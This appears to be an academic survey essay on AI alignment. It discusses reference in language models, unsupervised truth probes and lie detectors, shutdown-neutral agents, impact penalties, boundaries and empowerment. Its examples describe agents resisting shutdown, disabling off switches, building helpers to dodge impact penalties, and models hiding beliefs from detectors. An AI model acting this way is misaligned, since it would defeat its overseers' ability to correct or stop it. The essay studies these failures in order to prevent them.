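In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words of a language model trained only on text may refer to things in the world, even though the model has never observed a diamond or anything else it writes about. They imagine a student called Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence claiming that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which Kurt Gödel actually did. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, so he must be referring to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would refer to nobody, because their marks would lack the history that connects Luke's word to Peano. The words in a model's training data have similar histories leading back to the things they name. Mandelkern and Linzen leave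 open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the way that reference requires.

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history isn't enough to determine its reference. Every sample of H₂O that helped give "water" its meaning also contained oxygen, so the history can't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen. Adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists doesn't solve the problem, because chemists use "water" more or less strictly depending on the task. Speakers would have to defer to the right uses, and history alone doesn't explain how they do that. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models can have the intentions Kripke described, or if reference doesn't require deference, but doubts that either is true.

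Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) also stress intentions in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. If a person says that a bat is stuck in the window, their intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has no such intention and encodes "bat" the same way for both meanings. The claim about encoding looks weak, because Mandelkern and Linzen cite evidence that a language model's internal representations of an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses, depending on the context.

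Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that models' words can refer even if models have no mental states. Kripke required an intention so that a new speaker's use of a name would continue earlier uses. Training provides that continuity for a language model by making it use words as its training texts do. This seems the best answer to the worry about intentions. It also weakens Ostertag's objection, because human speakers had already settled that "water" refers to H₂O, and the model only has to inherit that reference.

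It is unclear how many words Mandelkern and Linzen's argument covers. In their internalist reply, *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), Baggio and Murphy accept it for a narrow class of expressions but warn against generalising it. An agent's instructions will contain words such as "safe" and "satisfied", which have no obvious equivalent of the moment when Feynman's parents named him.

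Cappelen and Dever think that existing externalist theories are too closely tailored to people. In their version, training replaces the naming ceremony. A credit-scoring program's output is about risk because programmers labelled past borrowers as high or low risk, and training scored the program against those labels. The scoring method may also affect the meaning. If the program gives a risky borrower a 0.001 chance of being risky instead of 0.01, one common scoring method increases the penalty by less than 2%, while another increases it by 50%. Programs trained on the same labels could therefore track different properties.

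Cappelen and Dever choose between possible interpretations of a program by asking which would give its users the most knowledge. This is a sensible way to interpret a credit score, but it suits goals less well. What an agent's goal is about could change because its users' interests changed, even if the agent behaved exactly as before.

### Does the designer have to supply the referent?

Externalists argue that something outside an agent helps to fix what its goal is about, but this doesn't imply that the designer has to specify it. Luke never had to identify Peano, and, as *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out, people can refer to black holes without having perceived one. If Koch is right, a model trained on human writing acquires a word that refers to diamonds without anybody showing it a diamond or defining one. The duplicates argument is compatible with this. Training could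 supply the referent, and structural conditions could then help to preserve it.

Preserving the original meaning of a system's categories could still be difficult. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training. It might correct its trainers' mistakes, discover a medically better category than cancer, or drift towards a useless pattern in blood chemistry. The training history is the same in all three cases, so we can't use it to determine which changes preserve the original meaning.

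Training can also give a model a word for something without making it care about that thing. By Koch's argument, the word "honesty" referred to honesty when the late o3 checkpoint used it, but that didn't make the checkpoint honest.

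## Can consistency alone find what a language model believes?

Suppose the vault's agent is a language model, and an inspector wants to know whether it believes the diamond is safe. Asking the model isn't enough, because it may have learned to say whatever its grader likes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed using a structural property of truth instead in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. They thought few other features of a model's activations would behave this way, so an inspector could search for one that does.

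### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" It turns each question *i* into two texts, one that ends in "Yes" ($x_i^+$) and one that ends in "No" ($x_i^-$), and records the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two sets comes from the last word. To remove it, the researchers subtract each set's average from every activation in that set.

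They then train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a number *p* between 0 and 1. The number is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

$$\big[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. The second term is 0.25 for answers of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.01 for answers of 0.9 and 0.1. Neither term uses the correct answers.

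Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on most of the questions. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (corrected for favouring one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers to other questions. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the activations can contain information that the model's answers don't reveal.

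The method sorts texts into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true, because the loss stays the same if we replace every *p* with 1 − *p* (0.9 becomes 0.1, for example). The researchers scored each probe using whichever labeling of the groups was more accurate, so no probe could score below 50%.

They also suggest a way to tell which group is true without labels. If we join one statement from each group with "and", the combined statement is false because one of its parts is false, so the group it falls into must be the false one. But this works only if we know which word means "and". Swapping true with false also swaps "and" with "or", so the reversed reading would fit equally well if "and" meant "or". As in de Blanc's corridor, we can choose between the two readings only if some symbols keep their meaning, and here English speakers supply that meaning.

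### Other features that pass the test

A reversed probe still separates true statements from false ones, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can have zero loss without doing so. Such a probe can track any yes-no property of the question, such as whether it has an odd number of letters. The probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

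The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. As with the flexible maps between networks and algorithms, the result depends heavily on how complicated the probe can be. A simple probe tends to find whatever stands out in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues deliberately added distractions.

In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. They trained 50 probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, starting each probe from different random values. The probes' accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of them separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

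In another experiment with a more natural distraction, each prompt mentioned, again at random, that somebody called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, Alice gave no opinion on the question, but earlier examples explained that she was an anti-capitalist who always answered wrongly about companies. Almost half the probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly answered correctly.

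Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may not have detected an opinion. When the prompt stated Alice's view, for example, a probe could have been detecting whether the same word appeared twice. But they expect the problem to persist even if researchers add more consistency conditions, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. Representing what many different people believe would help a model predict internet text.

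The same problem arises in the vault. "The diamond is safe" and "the owner would think the diamond is safe" are both consistent under negation, so a probe could track either.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that the method can fail without any planted distraction. They tested the probes on Meta's 30b LLaMA model, using simple factual sentences and their negations. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50–57%. Most had learned to detect negation. In one layer of the network, the average output was 0.99 for sentences without a "not" and 0.01 for sentences with one, although subtracting the averages was supposed to remove this difference.

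Training on correct labels did not solve the problem either. A probe trained on labelled sentences about other subjects correctly classified 83% of scientific statements but only 41% of their negations. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to 53%.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that consistency can't distinguish "true" from "true and commonly believed". This example is less convincing. If a truth is obscure, neither the statement nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so a probe for that property would give 0 to both, which would increase the loss. Their argument avoids this problem by using a different property for the negation, "false or not commonly believed". Their example "believed by most people" works better, because on familiar subjects most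 people believe either a statement or its negation.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a more demanding kind of consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a whole set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others. For a set *D* of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

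$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)-I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability. *P* is the probability that a pretrained language model gives to a label, given all the other labelled examples. *I*(*D*) counts logical contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to a maths problem "True", and *α* sets the balance between the sum and *I*(*D*).

For example, suppose we want to label the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and the reverse of each. A claim and its reverse must have different labels. The claims about honesty and code are logically independent, but a model given the first with the label "True" will predict "True" for the second as well.

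Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model considers most likely.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it compares the consistent alternatives and chooses the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. It sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search continues.

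The search repeats the last three steps and can return to earlier examples, so it can correct bad initial labels. The researchers then train the model on the labels it has produced. The table compares the resulting accuracy, in per cent, with training on labels from outside the model and with contrast-consistent search (CCS):

| Task | ICM | Outside labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
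| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | – |

Crowdworkers provided the outside labels for the third task, with one person judging each pair of replies. The labels for the other tasks were the benchmarks' reference answers. People who tried the blog task were right only about 60% of the time, so the method extracted an ability that they couldn't have taught.

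Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety, but worse on mathematics and coding.

ICM did no better than guessing on a task designed to be impossible. The researchers asked the model which of two poems was better, but counted a poem as better only if it mentioned the sun. The model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun, so consistency could not reveal the researchers' criterion.

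### Structure or pretraining?

The sun test helps show where ICM's success comes from. It used the same kind of logical rule as the task of comparing replies: if A is better than B, B can't be better than A. The tasks differed in whether the model had already learned to associate the concept the researchers wanted with the question.

ICM's score is still structural, because it would stay the same if we renamed every word in the data and in the model's vocabulary in the same way. But the probabilities in the score come from a model trained on text written by people who had done sums, read poems and argued about what was harmful. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence explicit. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all of them together, which is closely related to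 ICM's score.

In one of their examples, a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a person having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and at most 0.175 to any other combination. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent answer, although ketchup is more popular on fries and mustard is more popular on burgers. A model trained on people with other tastes would find a different answer most coherent. Qiu and colleagues prove that, when a learner also has some correct labels, coherence gives the best guarantee of accuracy if the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produced the correct answers. Whether this condition holds depends on something outside the model. They offer only a conjecture for learning without labels.

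Experiments also suggest that consistency adds little to what pretraining provides. Burns and colleagues tried a method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. Its accuracy was 70.1%, about one percentage point lower than that of contrast-consistent search.

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of ICM matter most. Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between its accuracy without examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. The random labels contain no information about the right answers, so the examples must mainly help the model recognise the task. Feeding the model's predictions back as new examples and removing contradictions closed 83–100% of the gap.

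Logical consistency matters more on some tasks than on others. When Wen and colleagues removed it, ICM almost always gave every example the same label on the task of comparing replies, but its results on the misconceptions task were only moderately worse.

The 90.9% on that task is also less impressive than it looks because, as Shrivastava and colleagues found, the consistency check used the correct answers. For a question about Europe's biggest city that doesn't host a national government, the check required London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg to receive the same label because all four are wrong. A model that could rule out London would label the other three correctly too. The researchers also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code, the accuracy of its labels for comparing replies rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

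Training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly another ten percentage points when the number of examples increased from 2,000 to about 30,000. Accuracy for the simpler unsupervised methods mostly stayed the same or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new, which a method that only draws out existing knowledge can't do.

### When truth is not the most prominent feature

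If these methods find whatever concept pretraining has made prominent, they should fail when another concept is more prominent than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with contrast-consistent search and several other methods, including one similar to ICM that needs less compute. When the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with a randomly chosen maths solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points.

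They also used political statements that had separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether the statements were accurate, almost every method sorted them mainly by political leaning. Another test mixed maths solutions with claims about political values, which have no agreed answer, and the methods assigned about the same confidence to both.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts, but that the next most prominent one need not be knowledge. It proposes grouping similar pairs and subtracting separate averages for each group. Canavan and colleagues tried this repair in a smaller set of tests, and it did not change their conclusions.

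Two newer studies tested detectors meant to reveal when a model is lying. In one of them, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They collected 8,916 responses and found that many of the eight probes were unreliable, especially at telling correct answers from incorrect ones given in the same role. This result is close to what Farquhar and colleagues had predicted.

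In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A detector that used the models' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this was partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs.

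The researchers noticed these failures because they already knew the right answers in every test. An owner who needs a probe because the agent's plans are too complicated to judge doesn't have those answers. If the probe had learned what the owner would believe instead of what was true, its reports would match the owner's impressions, and the owner would have no reason to doubt them.

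## Which safety properties can be stated without saying what is valuable?

An owner who can't find out what the guard believes or wants might settle for knowing that it will let people switch it off, or that it won't do much damage while pursuing whatever goal it has. Researchers have proposed several properties of this kind. None of them needs a list of human values, but each still has to refer to something in the world.

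### Having no preference about when to shut down

Most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being shut down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to lack this reason. A trajectory is a possible course of events up to the agent's shutdown, and its length is the time until then. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it prefers some trajectories to others of the same length but has no preference between any two of different lengths. "Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and has no preference if it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other.

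For example, an agent that cares only about paperclips learns that people want to switch it off. Resisting would cost it one paperclip but make a late shutdown much more likely:

| | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown, because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares the options within each column. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both columns, so the agent allows it.

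POST leads to this behaviour only under some further assumptions, because the agent is choosing between gambles, not definite lengths. The main one is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give up resources to make one of them more likely. Thornley compares it to a customer who wins a free ice cream, with the flavour decided by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavours has no reason to bribe the seller to bias the wheel. In the same way, the agent won't give up resources to change the odds of an early or late shutdown, a property Thornley calls Neutrality. Resisting shutdown almost always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have put towards its goal, so a neutral agent almost never resists.

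A stronger version of Neutrality ranks an option *X* by

$$\sum_{l}u_l(X_l)$$

where $X_l$ is what the option leads to if the trajectory has length *l*, and $u_l$ is the agent's utility function for trajectories of that length. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear. Such an agent can still make long-term investments, much as a person would who was certain that nothing they did could affect their chance of dying at any moment.

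Thornley's agent might be reckless. It would rather steal $2 than earn $1, even if the theft will almost certainly get it shut down before it can earn another $100. Thornley accepts this but replies that people could then shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the condition makes agents perform badly. In a game where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins, a POST agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra time would bring. Thorstad likens this to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because you would be better off with the money whether or not you go to jail. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison. The tax argument fails because people prefer paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, whereas the agent has no preference between a short trajectory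 and a long one. This reply defends the agent's rationality, but an owner who wanted the coins still misses out on them.

Thorstad also thinks an agent might respect a request to shut down, as a dog drops something tasty when its owner tells it to. But this requires the agent to care about what people want, and POST is meant for agents that don't.

### Training agents to be neutral

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to collect coins in small grids that contain a button for delaying shutdown. An agent plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier rounds. In round *i*, a coin of value *c* pays

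$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

Here *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same trajectory length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *m* is the most it could collect at that length, and *λ* is 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and it is the third round. A coin's reward is 0.9 times its basic reward if the agent chose the same length in both earlier rounds, and 1.11 times if it chose the other length twice. Since the agent can't remember which lengths it chose, its best strategy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

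A later account of the work, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes experiments with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, they gave the longer option an average probability of 99.5% and 79%. Afterwards, both were close to 50%. The researchers then asked a new kind of question, in which a model could sacrifice some of its score to make a late shutdown more likely:

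| | Average probability of paying, before and after | Questions where paying was the likeliest answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62%, 30% | 59%, 1% |
| Llama | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

The training questions involved no gambles, so this is some evidence that POST leads to Neutrality, as Thornley predicted. But a neutral agent would never accept a lower score to influence when it is shut down, and these models still assigned a probability of 23–30% to doing so. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when this would have raised its score at every length. It may have learned a simpler rule, such as not interfering with shutdown.

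### What counts as shutdown?

The questions told the models when shutdown would happen, but an agent in the world has to recognise it. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. Otherwise, a robot that is neutral about when it shuts down might not bother to avoid cars, because being hit would count as shutdown. Under the signal definition, a robot broken by a car has not been shut down and is earning nothing, so it has a reason to avoid being hit.

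The agent also has a reason to avoid an owner who wants to unplug it, because unplugging it doesn't send the signal either. The designers would therefore have to make sure that every method people might use to stop the agent counts as shutdown in its model, and that accidents don't.

A purely structural definition can't distinguish state D of the simplified vault, where the diamond is behind a bolted door, from state F, where it is gone. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) treats a shutdown state as one that the agent can't escape, and both D and F fit that definition.

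### Keeping other goals achievable

Impact measures are meant to make an agent pursue its task without changing much else. In attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, an action counts as high-impact if it changes how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$. Let $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ be the most the agent could expect to earn from $R_i$ after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

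$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The agent divides this penalty by the total it could expect to earn from the auxiliary functions after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a constant *λ*, and subtracts the product from its task reward. Suppose the guard could expect to earn 4 from one auxiliary function and 6 from another after doing nothing, but only 1 and 5 after welding the door shut. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the total is 10, so with *λ* = 0.67, the researchers' default, welding reduces the guard's task reward by about 0.27.

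The auxiliary functions don't have to reflect anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random. In a grid where the agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, five random functions were enough to make it go around the crate. They explain that a jammed crate interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that one random function was enough in much larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life.

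The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch can achieve more than one that has been switched off, so penalizing only losses wouldn't discourage it from disabling the switch. When Turner and colleagues tested a penalty for losses only, the agent disabled the switch.

### Compared with what?

The penalty needs a baseline, and some baselines lead to strange behaviour. An agent that compared the world with its starting state blocked a pallet that was moving towards a worker, because the pallet's arrival would have been a change. Another agent compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. It rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to be destroyed. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) found a similar incentive to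 interfere when they rewarded an agent for keeping future tasks possible. They removed it, at least in deterministic environments, by ignoring tasks that would have become impossible under a default policy.

Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. This version passed all five of their tests, but only when it used a model to look several steps ahead. Without this lookahead, disabling the off switch now seems to make little difference, because an agent that does nothing now may still be able to disable it on the next step. With one auxiliary function that rewards staying on, and *γ* = 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, compared with 250 if the alternative is shutdown.

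The designer has to choose an action that counts as doing nothing and hope that it is harmless. Some electric locks open when their signal stops. If the vault has one, the guard lets the thief in by doing nothing and is penalized for keeping the door locked. The condition is interface-fixed, so what it penalizes depends on the wiring.

The measure also depends on how the agent describes the world's states. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), impact measures are hard to apply outside simple environments such as grids because they require states to be observable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's strength during use. Its method has a guarantee on how often violations occur, but someone has to decide what counts as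 a violation.

### A helper without a penalty

Stuart Armstrong described a way round the penalty. A robot in a long corridor must get a robot onto a blue button at the far end. Squares at intervals along the wall would give it the power to teleport, which stands for becoming dangerously powerful. The only auxiliary function rewards standing on a red button that the robot could reach only by teleporting, so moving towards or away from the nearest of these squares incurs a penalty. The robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two steps from a teleporter.

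Now suppose the robot can build a second robot. It does so without moving closer to a teleporter, and then does nothing. The second robot walks to the teleporter and jumps straight to the blue button. The first robot's abilities haven't changed, so there is no penalty.

Turner replied that the problem resembles the easy problem of wireheading. The flaw is in how the designer measured power, and it should be possible to find a better measure without specifying human values. Others suggested that building a capable helper might change what the first robot could achieve, which would trigger the penalty. Armstrong answered that the robot only has to build a helper that doesn't make the auxiliary goals easier to achieve. This seems right as long as the measure tracks the powers of one robot. A measure that also covered its helpers would need to identify them.

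### Staying outside people's boundaries

An agent that has little effect on the vault could still have a large effect on its owner. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch tries to define the boundary of a living system without saying what the system wants. A designer might then be able to forbid an agent to cross that boundary. Critch divides the world at time *t* into the system's inside $V_t$, an active part of the boundary $A_t$ that carries influence outwards, a passive part $P_t$ that carries influence inwards, and the environment $E_t$. For a person, $V_t$ might be thoughts, $A_t$ speech and movement, $P_t$ the senses, and $E_t$ everything else.

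The idea builds on Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside statistically, so that once you know the blanket, the inside tells you nothing more about the outside. Critch requires this only approximately, and measures how much influence gets in without passing through the passive boundary:

$$I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1})\,;\,E_t\;\big|\;V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

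*I* is mutual information, the number of bits you learn from the environment about the person's next state when you already know their present state. It is zero if everything that affects the person comes through the senses.

Suppose the guard tosses a coin each night to decide whether to slip a tasteless sedative into the owner's drink. The drug bypasses the senses, so if its effect is unmistakable, the measure is one bit. But if the modeller counts the stomach lining as part of the passive boundary, the drug enters through the boundary and the measure is zero.

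In 2022, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a general objection of this kind to theories that treat Markov blankets as the real boundaries of organisms. A Markov blanket is a property of variables in a network that someone has drawn to represent the world. Treating it as a boundary in the world confuses the model with what it represents. Defenders reply that a blanket can correspond to a physical boundary if the model meets suitable conditions. That is reasonable, but the designer must then justify the model, and can't use the formula to do so.

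Even with a fixed model, the measure depends on which events are likely. If the guard drugs the owner every night, the drink never varies, so it provides no information and the measure falls to zero. One proposed remedy is to ask what would happen if somebody changed the drink, but this requires a list of the changes to consider. Moving objects are also a problem. If the variables describe fixed regions of space, no fixed set of them can follow a grasshopper that may hop either left or right. John Wentworth thinks a more general statistical definition could handle this, though he doesn't claim to have worked out the details.

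The definition does not specify whose boundaries an agent should respect, and both the thief and a bacterium have boundaries. It also would not prevent the guard from persuading the owner to stop caring about diamonds, because speech reaches the owner through the senses.

### Preserving people's power

Another approach rewards an agent for keeping people able to get what they want, whatever that is. One measure of this is empowerment, the greatest possible mutual information between a person's actions and what happens afterwards. If the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. A person who can walk into any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and locking four of the rooms reduces this to 2.

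In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues trained assistants to increase an estimate of a person's empowerment instead of inferring the person's goals. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes an earlier proposal to reward an agent in this way. But this measure can be misleading. An owner locked in a room with a million television channels has about 20 bits of empowerment, far more than one who can walk into eight rooms. To avoid this result, somebody has to decide which differences between outcomes matter, which is close to saying what is valuable.

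In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and combine it across people and over time. Their agent favours actions that increase the total but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one. They expect this to create many desirable incentives but also some troubling ones, because the agent might manipulate people's beliefs, move power between people, or sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a later paper on the same objective, lists the same risks.

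Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's combined power. But the agent calculates that power with its own model. If the model is wrong, people may need to pause the agent for that reason, and unlike Thornley's agent, it could refuse because of the same mistake.

The objective also has to identify the people it is meant to empower, because the mathematics of empowerment applies to anything whose actions have results, including a thief or another AI system. If the agent's concept of a human included chatbots, the agent could increase total empowerment by running more of them. Even if the agent identified people correctly, somebody would still have to decide how much a thief's power counts against the owner's.

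### The same outcome under another description

Structural Alignment tries to stop an agent from reinterpreting its goal. An agent could also keep its goal but redescribe its plans so that they no longer fall under a ban.

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, wants AI systems to place no value on their own survival. If *s* and *s′* are states of the world that differ only in whether the agent is running, its utility *U* and its success at its goal *G* must satisfy

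$$U(s)-U(s')=G(s)-G(s')$$

A guard that cares only about the diamond already meets this condition. It may still resist shutdown, because the diamond is safer with a guard on duty. Mao accepts that an agent may correctly judge that staying in operation serves its goal, and may act on that judgement. But he proposes a constraint that prevents the agent from treating its own existence as something that can vary when it reasons about means and ends.

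Suppose the guard obeys this constraint. Its world model contains a computer in the basement, and the guard has learned that the door stays bolted on nights when the computer has power, so it plans to protect the computer's power supply. Because the guard runs on that computer, the plan keeps it running without referring to the guard. A search for the best permitted plan will find this one if the constraint doesn't cover it, even if the guard isn't trying to cheat. To rule out such plans, the constraint would have to cover everything in the model that depends on whether the guard is running, which means identifying the guard in the world.

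Armstrong's robot also gets around a ban by producing the unwanted outcome in a form the ban doesn't cover. Its designers wanted no powerful robot in the corridor, but they penalized only the first robot's power.

POST is less vulnerable because it removes the agent's reason to resist shutdown instead of forbidding resistance. If the guard gains nothing by staying on, it also gains nothing by keeping the computer in the basement running. An agent could still block its off switch without trying to. Thornley describes one that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only off switch because that is the best site, and suggests installing several switches so that the agent is unlikely to cover them all by chance.

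Helpers are a harder case because an agent with no preference about when it shuts down may still prefer that another agent carries on its work, if that improves the result for every possible shutdown time. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that POST alone doesn't rule this out. Thornley replies that an agent's exact copies would be neutral too. Making a capable helper that isn't neutral would probably require training, which would be expensive and would leave the agent with an alignment problem of its own. A neutral agent also wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing in order to delay shutdown, so people would have a good chance of noticing. These replies are weaker if the agent can hire a model that another company has already trained, instead of having to make its own helpers.

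## How much connection to the world is enough?

Thornley's agent needs a signal that counts as shutdown, and an impact measure needs an action that counts as doing nothing. Both requirements refer to something outside the agent, but they take far less to specify than a list of human values. Specifying what an entire goal refers to can also take very little information. It is much harder to provide it in a form that a capable agent won't misread or corrupt.

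### Counting the bits

A short calculation gives the minimum. Take an agent's world model without its goal, and suppose the model has *G* symmetries. Of these, *H* leave the intended goal unchanged, while the others turn it into a different goal with the same structural properties. By a standard result in group theory, each version of the goal comes from exactly *H* symmetries, so there are *G*/*H* versions. If all are equally likely, picking out the intended one takes

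$$\log_2\frac{G}{H}\ \text{bits}$$

De Blanc's four-cell corridor has two symmetries if we can relabel the motor and sensor symbols. One reverses the corridor, and the trivial one moves nothing. Only the trivial symmetry preserves the goal of standing at the right end, so that goal needs one bit. The goal of standing at either end needs none, because both symmetries preserve it.

Now suppose the agent's model contains ten interchangeable boxes:

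| Goal | Versions | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Guard all the boxes equally | 1 | 0 |
| Guard one particular box | 10 | 3.3 |
| Guard a particular five | 252 | 8.0 |
| Guard all ten in a particular order of priority | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |

With *n* boxes, *G* is *n*!. The goal of guarding one box is unchanged by the (*n* − 1)! rearrangements of the others, so it needs log₂ *n* bits. Even if *n* were 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, 266 bits would be enough, which is less than a line of text.

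The bits have to reach the agent in a form that breaks the symmetry. A buzzer that sounds only while the agent in the corridor is standing at the right end does this. Sending the digit 1 helps only if the agent already knows which end 1 stands for.

The count is only a lower bound, because wrong goals need not be symmetric copies of the right one. An agent in the three-state vault could value T, D or F, so choosing among them takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Requiring that the agent can remain in the state it values rules out T, which supplies 0.58 bits. The remaining bit, which decides between D and F, has to come from outside.

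In a model with no symmetries, the count is zero. A designer could then pick out the right state with a purely structural description, but would need to know what the model's states correspond to in order to write that description.

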